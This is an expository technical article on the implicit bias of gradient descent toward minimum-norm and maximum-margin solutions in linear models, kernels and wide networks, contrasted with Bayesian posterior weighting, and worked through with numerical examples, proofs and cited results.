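# Implicit bias of gradient descent toward maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions, compared with Bayesian posterior weighting

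## Many solutions fit the data, and a learner must choose or average

The implicit bias of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit the training data rather than others, when no penalty in the training objective creates that tendency. This matters because large models usually have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so many settings of those numbers fit the examples perfectly but give different predictions for new cases. Gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at one of these settings. Bayesian statistics instead gives every setting a probability and averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by those probabilities.

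### Linear models, losses and gradient descent

A model is a function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. A linear model takes an input x of d numbers, multiplies each by a parameter called a weight, and adds the results: w·x = w1·x1 + … + wd·xd. In regression, this sum is the prediction, such as a price or a temperature. In classification, the sum is a score whose sign gives the label, +1 or −1.

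Training adjusts w until the predictions agree with n examples with known outputs. A loss function measures the disagreement. Squared loss, the usual choice for regression, is (w·x − y)² and is zero when the prediction equals y. Logistic loss, the usual choice for classification, is log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))). It shrinks as the score w·x moves further to the correct side of zero, but it stays positive for every finite w.

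Gradient descent lowers the average loss L by repeatedly taking a small step opposite to the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size. Many theorems concern gradient flow, the version with infinitesimally small steps. Vardi's survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes it as often easier to analyse.

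### One equation, two unknowns

Take a model with two weights and a single training example: the input (1, 2) with the output 5. A perfect fit requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the solutions form a line of points (1 + 2t, 2 − t) in the plane of possible weights, where t is any number. Each point is an interpolating solution, a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly. Four of them appear below with two measures of their size and their outputs at two new inputs.

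| Weights (w1, w2) | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute values | Output at (2, 4) | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3.16 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

All solutions make the same prediction at (2, 4), which is twice the training input. At (1, 0), each solution predicts its own value of w1, which can be any number along the line. Squared loss is zero for all four rows, so it gives no reason to prefer one.

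The two middle columns are norms, which measure the size of a vector. "Norm" on its own means the Euclidean length, √(w1² + w2²). By that measure, (1, 2) is the smallest solution on the line. By the sum of absolute values, (0, 2.5), which ignores the first input number, is smaller than (1, 2). Which solution is smallest therefore depends on the norm. Zhao (2026) makes this point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, using the same line shrunk by a factor of five.

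In general, n examples and d weights give n equations in d unknowns. If d exceeds n and the equations have a solution, they have infinitely many. *Deep learning* (2021), a statistical review of the field, gives the dimension of the solution space as d − n or more. A linear model with a million weights and fifty thousand examples has at least 950,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. These directions span the null space of the data. In the small example, the null space is the line along (2, −1), because 1·2 + 2·(−1) = 0.

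A learner could shrink the set of solutions by choosing a narrower class of models. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that several members of the chosen class may still tie for the lowest training error, so the learner also needs a way to choose among them. Classical learning theorists could mostly ignore this second choice because their guarantees hold for every member of a sufficiently restricted class at once. For the very large classes of modern networks, those guarantees become vacuous, and how the learner breaks ties starts to matter.

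### The same example as classification

Suppose the input (1, 2) has the label +1 instead of the output 5. A linear classifier labels it correctly if its score is positive, w1 + 2·w2 > 0, which holds for half the plane of weights. Data are separable when some linear classifier labels every example correctly, as here. The version space is the set of all classifiers in the model class that label every example correctly. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every score but changes no label, so only the direction of w matters. The version space is therefore a half circle of directions less than 90 degrees from (1, 2).

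These classifiers differ in their margin, which is the smallest value of label times score over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. All four rows of the table have a score of 5 on the training input, and so the same logistic loss, but their margins are 5 divided by their norms: 2.24 for (1, 2), 2 for (0, 2.5), 1.58 for (3, 1) and 1 for (5, 0). With a single example, the maximum-margin classifier and the minimum-norm regression solution point in the same direction. With several examples, they solve different problems, because the margin depends only on the examples closest to being misclassified, while a regression solution must match every output exactly.

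Logistic loss also has no minimum on separable data. If the weights (1, 2) separate the data, doubling them to (2, 4) lowers the loss, and doubling them again to (4, 8) lowers it further. Training therefore never reaches a final set of weights, and the solution can only be described by the direction in which the weights grow.

### Return one solution, or weight them all

One response to the surplus of solutions is a selection rule, which maps the training data (and possibly the starting point of training) to one interpolating solution. Many such rules have the form

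ŵ = the w that minimises R(w), among all w that fit the training data,

where R is some measure of size. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, study the case in which R is a norm. Explicit rules of this kind are old. The surprise in the research on implicit bias is that plain gradient descent turns out to follow one although nobody wrote R into the objective: with squared loss and a start at zero it reaches the shortest solution, and with logistic loss on separable data its direction approaches the one with the widest margin, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved.

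The other response is posterior weighting. It starts from a prior p(w), a probability for each setting of the weights before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed training outputs D if w were true. The prediction for a new input x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw, with p(w | D) proportional to p(D | w) · p(w).

A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings of the weights, counting each prediction in proportion to the setting's prior probability times the probability that setting assigns to the observed data.

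Suppose the prior allows only four settings: (1, 2) with probability 0.4, (3, 1) with 0.2, (5, 0) with 0.1 and (1, 1.5) with 0.3. The last one predicts 4 at the training input, where the observed output is 5. If outputs contain no noise, its likelihood is zero, and so is its posterior probability. The other three keep their relative probabilities, which rescale to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. At the new input (1, 0) they predict 1, 3 and 5, and the weighted average is 15/7, or about 2.1. The learner also knows the spread of those three predictions, which it would lose by selecting a single setting.

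If the outputs contain noise, solutions that do not interpolate the data also get posterior weight. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) gives the likelihood for the linear model with Gaussian noise, which falls exponentially with the total squared loss. With a noise standard deviation of 1, a miss of 1 multiplies the likelihood by about 0.61, and (1, 1.5) ends with roughly a fifth of the posterior. In the problem studied in *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026), a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior will typically fail to fit the training data exactly.

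*Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) shows that, for classification without label noise, the posterior is simply the prior restricted to the version space and rescaled to sum to one. With a uniform prior over directions, the posterior in the one-example problem is uniform over the half circle. About 65 percent of the classifiers in that half circle label the new input (1, 0) as +1, so the posterior vote is +1. In general, no single linear classifier reproduces such votes at every input, which is part of why they take a lot of computation.

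Choosing one solution and averaging over many can give the same prediction. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as posterior weighting with all the weight on one setting. They say this approximation works well when the posterior is sharply peaked and the settings near the peak make similar predictions. At the input (2, 4) it is exact, since every solution on the line predicts 10. At (1, 0) the solutions predict different values, so the approximation may be poor. Wilson and Izmailov think neural networks are usually closer to the second case, because the data leave many different settings almost equally plausible.

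### Three ways for every perfect fit to be wrong

Both approaches look safest when the true function is among the interpolating solutions. This assumption can fail in three ways, which call for different remedies.

**The labels are noisy.** Suppose the true weights are (1, 1.5), so the average output at (1, 2) is 4, but noise raised the observed value to 5. The true weights are then not on the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, and all weights on that line predict 5 at (1, 2) instead of 4. Vardi gives a similar example with points drawn from a cubic curve plus a little noise, where a polynomial of degree eight fits the points more closely than a cubic but predicts worse between them. A model with more weights than examples can usually fit a wrong label as easily as a right one, so zero training error doesn't show whether the labels it fit were right.

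**The truth lies outside the model class.** If we now remove the noise and the true relation is y = x1 + x2², the output at (1, 2) is exactly 5, so the training output is correct and the line of solutions is the same as before. No linear function equals x1 + x2² everywhere, so no point on the line is right and the model class is misspecified. The learner can still aim for the best in class, the member with the lowest expected loss on new data. Which member that is depends on which inputs occur. Sterkenburg and colleagues split the expected error into the approximation error, which is the error of the best in class, and the estimation error, which the learner adds by failing to find it. More data can reduce only the estimation error. Some misspecification is probably normal. Wilson and Izmailov discuss fitting a curve to monthly airline passenger numbers and expect the truth to lie outside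 all three of their candidate classes, polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 10,000. They prefer the largest class, which can come closer to the truth but also leaves by far the most interpolating solutions to choose among.

**The test inputs have components in directions that the training data never constrained.** Suppose the labels are clean and the truth is linear, say (3, 1), which lies on the line. The training inputs are all multiples of (1, 2), and the test input is (2, −1). The correct output is 5, but the solution (1, 2) gives 0, (5, 0) gives 10, and other points on the line give every other number. This is a weaker sense of "no interpolating solution is correct" than the first two, because one interpolating solution is correct. But the training data don't distinguish it from the others, and more examples at multiples of (1, 2) would not help, so a learner that picks it has been lucky or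 had a good prior.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) give a practical example in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black and have the value zero, so any weight attached to one has no effect on the fit. They prove that if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior. If a test image then has a bright corner, the weight, still distributed according to the prior, affects the prediction. They distinguish this from misspecification, since their model class contains a reasonable solution.

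### When no perfect fit exists

All three cases assume that interpolating solutions exist, but sometimes there are none. If the input (1, 2) appears twice, once with the output 5 and once with 6, no weights fit both examples. Squared loss is then lowest along the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5.5, where the error on each example is one half. A learner can therefore have many equally good weights to choose from even when a perfect fit is impossible.

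Noise produced that conflict, but misspecification can produce one too. If the true relation is y = x1 + x2², the clean examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have output 1. Fitting both exactly requires both weights to equal 1, which gives 3 at (1, 2), where the output is 5. Adding these two examples to the original one therefore exposes the misspecification as training error. In an overparameterized model, one with more parameters than examples, training error seldom reveals misspecification.

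In classification, the analogous problem is an empty version space, which leaves the noise-free posterior undefined because no classifier fits all the training labels. Herbrich and colleagues describe a likelihood that avoids this by giving a wrong label probability exp(−β)/(1 + exp(−β)) instead of zero. Each training error then reduces a classifier's posterior weight without making it zero, and a larger β makes the reduction greater.

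### The questions this leaves

The first question, as Zhao puts it, is which of the zero-error solutions gradient descent finds. This is a mathematical question about an algorithm, and it has exact answers for linear models.

It is harder to say whether the solution found is a good one, and researchers disagree about how much is known. Vardi argues that for linear classifiers, the preference for wide margins explains good predictions, because theorems bound the error of any classifier with a large margin. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly to explaining the selected solution's success by calling it "simple". They argue that classical theory ties good prediction to the simplicity of a whole model class, and that no comparable theorem covers properties of an individual model, such as a low norm. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a margin bound is informative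 only if the margin achieved is large, and the widest margin available on a given dataset may be narrow. In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) study which bias would predict best. They find that it depends on the noise, the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the true weights, none of which gradient descent takes into account.

A selection rule also gives no measure of confidence. In the regression example, it predicts 1 at the input (1, 0) and 10 at (2, 4), without indicating that the data determine the second prediction but not the first. Posterior weighting does show this difference, but the size of the spread at (1, 0) comes from the prior. How far to trust that spread when the prior, the noise model or the model class is wrong is a separate problem.

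## Squared loss: gradient descent finds the nearest solution that fits

For a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent ends at the interpolating solution closest to its starting point. The proof is short and shows which changes to the training procedure affect the endpoint.

### The proof

Write the n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ as the rows of a matrix X, and the outputs as a vector y. It is convenient to use half the average squared loss, which removes a factor of 2 from the gradient and otherwise only rescales the step size:

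L(w) = (1/2n) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², with gradient ∇L(w) = (1/n) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ.

The gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the current error on that example. Every step therefore adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the total change w − w0 is also a linear combination of them after any number of steps. The part of w0 perpendicular to all the training inputs, its component in the null space, does not change.

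Now suppose training converges to an interpolating solution w*. Any other interpolating solution makes the same training predictions, so it equals w* + z for some z in the null space. Since w* − w0 is a combination of training inputs and z is perpendicular to all of them, Pythagoras's theorem gives

‖w* + z − w0‖² = ‖w* − w0‖² + ‖z‖².

Every other interpolating solution is therefore further from w0 than w* is. Solving for w* gives

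w* = w0 + X⁺(y − Xw0),

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, equal to Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when no training input is a combination of the others. The vector y − Xw0 holds the errors at the start, and X⁺ turns them into the smallest change of weights that removes them. From w0 = 0, the limit is X⁺y, the minimum-norm solution.

This argument assumed that gradient descent converges. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, give the exact weights after every step, and the condition for convergence follows from them. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. The d eigenvectors are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the training inputs along its eigenvector. A step of size η multiplies the remaining error in the weights along eigenvector j by 1 − ηsⱼ. If η is between 0 and 2/s₁, this factor has absolute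 value below 1 wherever sⱼ is positive, so the error shrinks to zero. In the null space, sⱼ is zero and the factor is 1, so the weights don't change in those directions.

The same formula applies when no weights fit the data exactly. Gradient descent then converges to the point closest to w0 among those with the lowest squared loss. For example, if the input (1, 2) appears once with the output 5 and once with 6, gradient descent from zero converges to (1.1, 2.2).

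### Two starting points

In this example, the only training input is (1, 2), its output is 5, and the step size is 0.1. When the weights start at (0, 0), the prediction is 0 and the error is −5, so the first step adds 0.1 · 5 · (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The prediction is now 2.5 and the error has halved, so the next step is half as long. The weights go through (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75) towards (1, 2).

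If the weights start at (3, 0), the prediction is 3 and the error is −2. The weights then move through (3.2, 0.4) and (3.3, 0.6) towards (3.4, 0.8), which also fits, since 3.4 + 2 · 0.8 = 5. At the new input (1, 0), the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 3.4. The input (2, −1) is perpendicular to the training input, so the second model predicts 6 there both before and after training.

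The step size doesn't change either endpoint if it is below 0.4. With a step size of 0.3, every step overshoots the line of solutions, but the weights still converge to the same point. At 0.4, weights that start at (0, 0) alternate between (0, 0) and (2, 4) forever.

Practitioners often start from small random weights instead of zero. In a linear model with a million weights and fifty thousand examples, on average at least 95 percent of the squared length of a random starting vector lies in directions along which training never changes the weights. The effect of this leftover part on predictions depends on the size of the starting weights and on how far the test inputs extend in those directions.

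An explicit penalty removes this dependence on the starting point. Ridge regression adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where λ > 0 sets the penalty's strength. Gradient descent then multiplies the null-space part of the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so that part shrinks toward zero and all starting points lead to the same solution. In the example, that solution is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2), or about (0.83, 1.67) for λ = 1. Zhao proves that the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution as λ shrinks to zero. A tiny penalty therefore gives nearly the same answer as no penalty from a start at zero, but a very different answer from a start at (3, 0). Reaching that answer can take many steps, since with λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 the null-space part needs about 700 steps to halve.

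### Mini-batches and momentum leave the endpoint unchanged

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a few randomly chosen examples. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that each step is still a combination of training inputs, so the proof still applies. It also applies with momentum, which adds a multiple of the previous step to the current one, because the previous step was such a combination too. They state the momentum result for training that starts at zero, though the argument works from any starting point if the first step carries no momentum. In all these cases, the result holds only if training reaches zero loss. Step size, batch size and momentum then affect the path and speed of training but not the endpoint, which depends only on the data and the starting point.

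The exact form of the loss also matters little. Gunasekar and colleagues prove the result for any loss that reaches its minimum at a single finite prediction, the correct output. This includes the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than squared loss for large errors, but not logistic loss, which keeps falling as the score grows.

The proof does not apply to optimizers that multiply each coordinate of the gradient by its own factor, as Adam does. Multiplying the coordinates of (1, 2) by different factors gives a vector that is not a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights can gain a component in the null space.

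### The nearest solution depends on the units

Suppose the second feature is a length in centimetres, and someone records it in millimetres instead. The training input becomes (1, 20), and the output is still 5. The shortest solution is now 5/401 times (1, 20), or about (0.012, 0.249). A weight of 0.249 per millimetre is a weight of 2.49 per centimetre, so in the original units gradient descent has moved from (1, 2) to about (0.01, 2.49). Other factors give other solutions:

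| Second feature multiplied by | Solution in the original units | Output at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (4.81, 0.10) | 4.81 |
| 0.41 | (3, 1) | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 10 | (0.01, 2.49) | 0.01 |

Rescaling this one feature can produce any solution strictly between (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). Every row has the same data and the same set of linear functions, and the rows differ only in how much moving each weight adds to the distance that gradient descent minimises. With the second feature in millimetres, gradient descent from zero minimises w1² + (w2/10)² in the original units, so a large second weight adds little to the total. This is a special case of a result by Gunasekar and colleagues for quadratic norms √(wᵀDw), where D is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/100.

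Which solution is "shortest" therefore depends on how the functions are parameterized. Standardising every feature to the same variance, which many people treat as routine, also selects a different interpolating solution. A nonlinear change of parameters can replace the Euclidean norm with a different measure of size. Zhao trains the square roots of the weights instead of the weights, starting from tiny equal positive values, and gradient descent converges close to the nonnegative solution whose weights have the smallest sum. On the line w1 + 2·w2 = 5, that solution is (0, 2.5).

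This weakens a natural explanation, that gradient descent predicts well because its solution is short. The explanation is incomplete without a reason why length in those particular units is the right measure for the problem.

### Kernels: the smallest norm in a function space

The proof uses only sums and inner products, so it still works if a fixed map φ first turns each input into a longer list of features, even an infinite one. The model f(x) = w·φ(x) is linear in w but can be a curve in x. From zero, gradient descent reaches weights of the form w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), and the function becomes

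f(x) = Σ αᵢ · k(xᵢ, x), where k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

The function k is the kernel. Training and prediction need only its values, so the features never have to be computed explicitly. To fit the outputs exactly, the coefficients must satisfy Kα = y, where K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If K is invertible, the squared length of the resulting weight vector is yᵀK⁻¹y.

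Each function in the kernel's function space has a norm, the length of the shortest w that represents it. Gradient descent from zero converges to the interpolating function with the smallest norm. For example, if inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the kernel is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′), every function in the space has f(0) = 0, and its squared norm is the integral of its squared slope. The interpolating function with the smallest norm then joins the origin and the data points with straight lines and stays flat after the last point. A different kernel gives a different norm and so a different curve through the same points. The choice of kernel therefore affects which solution gradient descent finds, as the choice of units did for the two weights.

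### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its parameters θ, but close to its starting parameters θ0 it is approximately linear:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ0) + ∇f(x, θ0)·(θ − θ0).

If this approximation stays accurate throughout training, the network behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of ∇f(x, θ0), the gradient with respect to the parameters. The parameters then converge to approximately the nearest interpolating solution, and the learned function is the initial function plus the smallest-norm correction that makes it fit the training data. The kernel of these gradient features is the neural tangent kernel.

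The approximation holds if the network is wide enough and its starting weights are suitably scaled, because a very wide network can fit the data while each parameter barely moves. Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, report that the best guarantees of reaching zero training error with arbitrary labels needed a width proportional to the square of the number of examples. For fifty thousand examples and a constant of 1, that is 2.5 billion hidden units. These are sufficient conditions, so narrower networks may behave the same way without a proof. Bowman and Montúfar also show that, along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix, the deviation from kernel training is at most proportional to the change in the kernel divided by the eigenvalue. The network can therefore follow the kernel model closely along eigenvectors with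 large eigenvalues while departing from it along those with small ones.

For networks with one hidden layer, Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, work out which function the network learns. Their simplest case has one input and m hidden ReLU units, each of which outputs zero when its own input is negative and passes it through unchanged when it is positive. The function is then made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on. They draw the starting weights at random, subtract a suitable straight line from the outputs, and train on all examples at once with small steps. For large enough m, training reaches zero error. With high probability, the learned function also stays within a constant times 1/√m of the function g that fits the data and minimises

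∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where f₀ is the initial function and the integral runs over the range of the training inputs in which ζ is positive. The second derivative measures curvature, so gradient descent adds as little bending as it can, and a network a hundred times wider comes ten times closer to this ideal.

The weight ζ(x) is the initial density of kinks near x, times the average squared input weight of the units that bend there. If the starting weights and biases come from uniform distributions and the biases spread widely enough to cover the data, ζ is constant. The added function is then a natural cubic spline, the classical smooth curve through a set of points. With standard Gaussian weights and biases, the penalty 1/ζ(x) is proportional to (1 + x²)². The penalty for bending is 25 times as large at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the learned curve has more of its curvature near the origin.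 The starting distribution therefore determines both the initial function, which remains in the result, and the norm used to measure the correction.

Jin and Montúfar prove a similar theorem for several input variables. For a suitable symmetric starting distribution, the correction is a weighted sum of cubed distances to the training inputs plus a linear function. These results don't describe networks whose features change substantially during training.

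### Stopping before the fit is perfect

Training often stops before it reaches an interpolating solution, and the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n show what it has learned by then. Under gradient flow from zero, the weights at time t contain a fraction

1 − exp(−sᵢt)

of the minimum-norm solution's component along eigenvector i. Take the training inputs (2, 0) and (0, 0.2) with outputs 2 and 1. The interpolating solution is (1, 5), and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.02. At time 1, the weights are about (0.86, 0.10), so the first weight is nearly finished and the second has barely started. At time 100, they are about (1, 4.3).

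This order can be useful because the second weight is more sensitive to errors in the data. An error of 1 in the second output would move the final second weight by 5, because the input is only 0.2, while the same error in the first output would move the first weight by 0.5. Stopping early reduces the effect of errors on the second weight, but gradient descent then also learns less of that weight's true value.

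Ridge regression has a similar effect. It keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of each component. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the two with λ set to 1/t:

| Eigenvalue times stopping time | Fraction kept by early stopping | Fraction kept by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.667 |
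| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

The early-stopping fraction is always between 1 and 1.2985 times the ridge fraction. Ali and colleagues use this to prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times that of the ridge weights. The bound holds at every stopping time, for any training inputs and any true weights, if the outputs are a linear function of the inputs plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance. For predictions at new inputs, they prove the bound only on average over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction.

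If both methods use their best settings, the average error of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. This ratio cannot fall below 1 because the best-tuned ridge estimate is also the Bayesian estimate for a Gaussian version of this problem. In simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio was 1.0036, much closer to 1 than the theorem requires.

Later work seems to disagree about which method is better. Stark and Steinberger prove that early stopping never quite reaches the error of the best-tuned ridge regression, except in degenerate cases. They recommend adding the ridge penalty to gradient descent and running it for longer, because with the right λ the error falls at every step. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, conclude instead that gradient descent dominates ridge. On every well-specified linear problem that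 meets their conditions on the inputs and noise, its excess error is at most a constant factor times ridge's. On some problems, ridge's error, even with the best λ, is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples.

Both results can hold because they concern different true weights. Stark and Steinberger average over all directions equally, and in that case ridge is optimal and early stopping can only come close. They note that their results fail if the true weights lie along the leading eigenvector. Early stopping has the advantage there, as the last row of the table suggests. Ridge still misses 9 percent of a strong component when early stopping misses almost none. Reducing λ would fix this, but it would also let in more of the weak components. "Dominates" also allows gradient descent to be worse by a constant factor, so it is consistent with a small, permanent gap.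 If the true weights probably lie mostly along the strong directions, early stopping looks like the better choice.

Early stopping also resembles a ridge penalty for losses other than squared loss. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for every smooth convex loss, the early-stopped weights and the matching penalised weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) derives general inequalities of this kind. They are coarser than the exact formulas for least squares but still tight enough to bound the prediction error of early-stopped models.

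Wide networks in the kernel regime follow the same pattern. Jin and Montúfar show that after t steps, such a network approximates a smoothing spline, a curve that accepts some error on the data in order to bend less. The penalty on bending shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Bowman and Montúfar find that the error along each eigenvector of the kernel decays at a rate equal to the corresponding eigenvalue. In experiments they cite from 2019 and 2020, networks fitted the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying parts, so stopping early mostly leaves out fine detail.

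## Logistic loss: gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction

When gradient descent minimizes logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction from every starting point. This differs from squared loss, where the point that gradient descent converges to depends on where it started.

### The theorem

The maximum-margin direction is the direction of the vector ŵ that solves the hard-margin problem:

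minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

At the solution ŵ, the smallest value of label times score, yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ), is 1, so the margin is 1/‖ŵ‖. The shortest vector that meets the constraints therefore has the widest margin. The support vectors are the examples for which yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) = 1.

Soudry and colleagues study the total loss Σ ℓ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)), which differs from the average loss only by a factor that the step size can absorb. They assume the following:

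- The data are separable.
- The loss ℓ(u) is positive and falls steadily toward zero as u, the label times the score, grows. Its slope changes by at most β per unit of u and does not vanish for very negative u.
- The loss has an exponential tail, which means that for large u its slope is very close to −c·exp(−au) for some positive constants a and c. For logistic loss, both constants are 1.
- The step size is below 2/(βs), where s is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. For logistic loss, β is 1/4, so the limit is 8/s.

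From any starting point, the weights after t steps are then

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

For almost all datasets, the residual ρ(t) stays bounded. The exceptions have probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. For these exceptions, the residual grows no faster than log log t. The first term eventually dominates in every case, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

Soudry and colleagues prove a similar result for more than two classes, with one weight vector per class and the cross-entropy loss, which generalises logistic loss. According to *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), later researchers extended the two-class result to stochastic gradient descent, momentum and arbitrarily large step sizes. Some other optimizers, including Adam, can converge to a different direction.

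### Why the closest examples determine the direction

The first part of the argument shows that the weights must grow forever. Let v be any vector that separates the data. The inner product of v with the gradient is

v·∇L(w) = Σ ℓ′(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) · yᵢ(v·xᵢ).

Every term is negative, because ℓ′ is negative and v classifies every example correctly. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w. But gradient descent with small enough steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient toward zero. This can happen only if the score of every example grows without limit on the correct side, which sends the loss to zero and the norm of w to infinity.

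The second part shows which examples matter once the scores are large. Each example's input is weighted by about exp(−u) in the gradient. If two examples have scores of 10 and 20, the first has about 22,000 times the weight of the second. When both scores double, the ratio rises to about 490 million. So if the direction of w converges, the examples with the smallest margin in that direction eventually supply nearly all of every step.

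The accumulated steps then swamp the starting point, so the limiting direction is a combination of those examples alone. After rescaling so that the smallest score is 1, the limit satisfies

ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) > 1.

These are the hard-margin problem's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum under inequality constraints. Because the problem is convex, only its unique solution meets them. In a nonconvex problem, a point can meet them without being optimal.

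The full proof has to establish that the direction converges, which this sketch assumes, and explain the factor log t. If w is about ŵ·log t, each support vector has a score of about log t, so its weight in the gradient is about exp(−log t) = 1/t. Steps proportional to 1/t have a sum that grows like log t, which is consistent with the assumed growth.

### A dataset with a known answer

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 16 points in the plane. The four support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), labeled +1, and their negatives, labeled −1. The solution is ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), since 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1.5 = 1 and the other three support vectors give the same value. Its length is 1/√2, so the margin is √2, or about 1.41. The KKT conditions hold with αᵢ = 1/8 for all four support vectors.

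If we keep only these four points, replace logistic loss by its tail exp(−u), and start gradient flow at zero, the weights have an exact formula. By symmetry, the two weights stay equal. If both are a, every score is 2a, and a grows at the rate 4·exp(−2a). The solution is

w = (0.5, 0.5) · log(1 + 8 · time).

With a step size of 1/8, t steps take t/8 units of time, so w is about ŵ·log(1 + t). The length of w is about 4.9 after a thousand steps, 9.8 after a million and 19.5 after a trillion. Doubling the length requires squaring the number of steps, because log t² = 2·log t.

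This dataset is unusually easy because its symmetry makes the first step point in the maximum-margin direction. A less symmetric example has two training inputs, (1, 1) and (1, −3), both labeled +1. Here ŵ = (1, 0), and the KKT coefficients are 3/4 and 1/4. The first input pushes the second weight up, and the second input pushes it down three times as hard per unit of gradient weight. These pushes balance when exp(−w2) = 3·exp(3·w2), which gives w2 = −log(3)/4, or about −0.27. The second weight stays near this value, so the direction approaches (1, 0) only because the first weight keeps growing, as log(time) + 0.56.

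| Training time | Angle from the maximum-margin direction | Margin achieved (maximum is 1) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 2.1° | 0.963 | 10⁻³ |
| 10⁶ | 1.1° | 0.981 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | 0.56° | 0.990 | 10⁻¹² |

### The direction converges far more slowly than the loss

The results in the table follow the general rates. For almost every dataset, Soudry and colleagues prove that the distance between w(t)/‖w(t)‖ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖ is at most a constant times 1/log t. The shortfall in the margin shrinks at the same rate, while the loss falls as 1/t. They construct examples showing that these rates cannot be improved in general. Vardi notes that gradient descent therefore generally needs a number of steps exponential in 1/γ to come within a distance γ of the maximum-margin direction.

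The influence of the starting weights also fades slowly. As with squared loss, training never changes the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all training inputs. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2) with the label +1, and the weights start at (2, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Under gradient flow with the loss exp(−u), the weights are (2, −1) + (0.2, 0.4)·log(1 + 5 · time). The model classifies the training example correctly at every time after 0. But at the new input (−1, 1), the score starts at −3 and becomes positive, matching the maximum-margin classifier, only at a time of about 650,000, long after training looks complete. The theorem's claim that the starting weights don't matter is therefore true in the limit but can be badly wrong for a realistic training run.

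Gradient descent may not need to get so close to the maximum-margin direction to predict well. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that, on separable data, gradient descent avoids overfitting after far fewer steps, because by then it has a large enough margin on a large enough share of the training examples.

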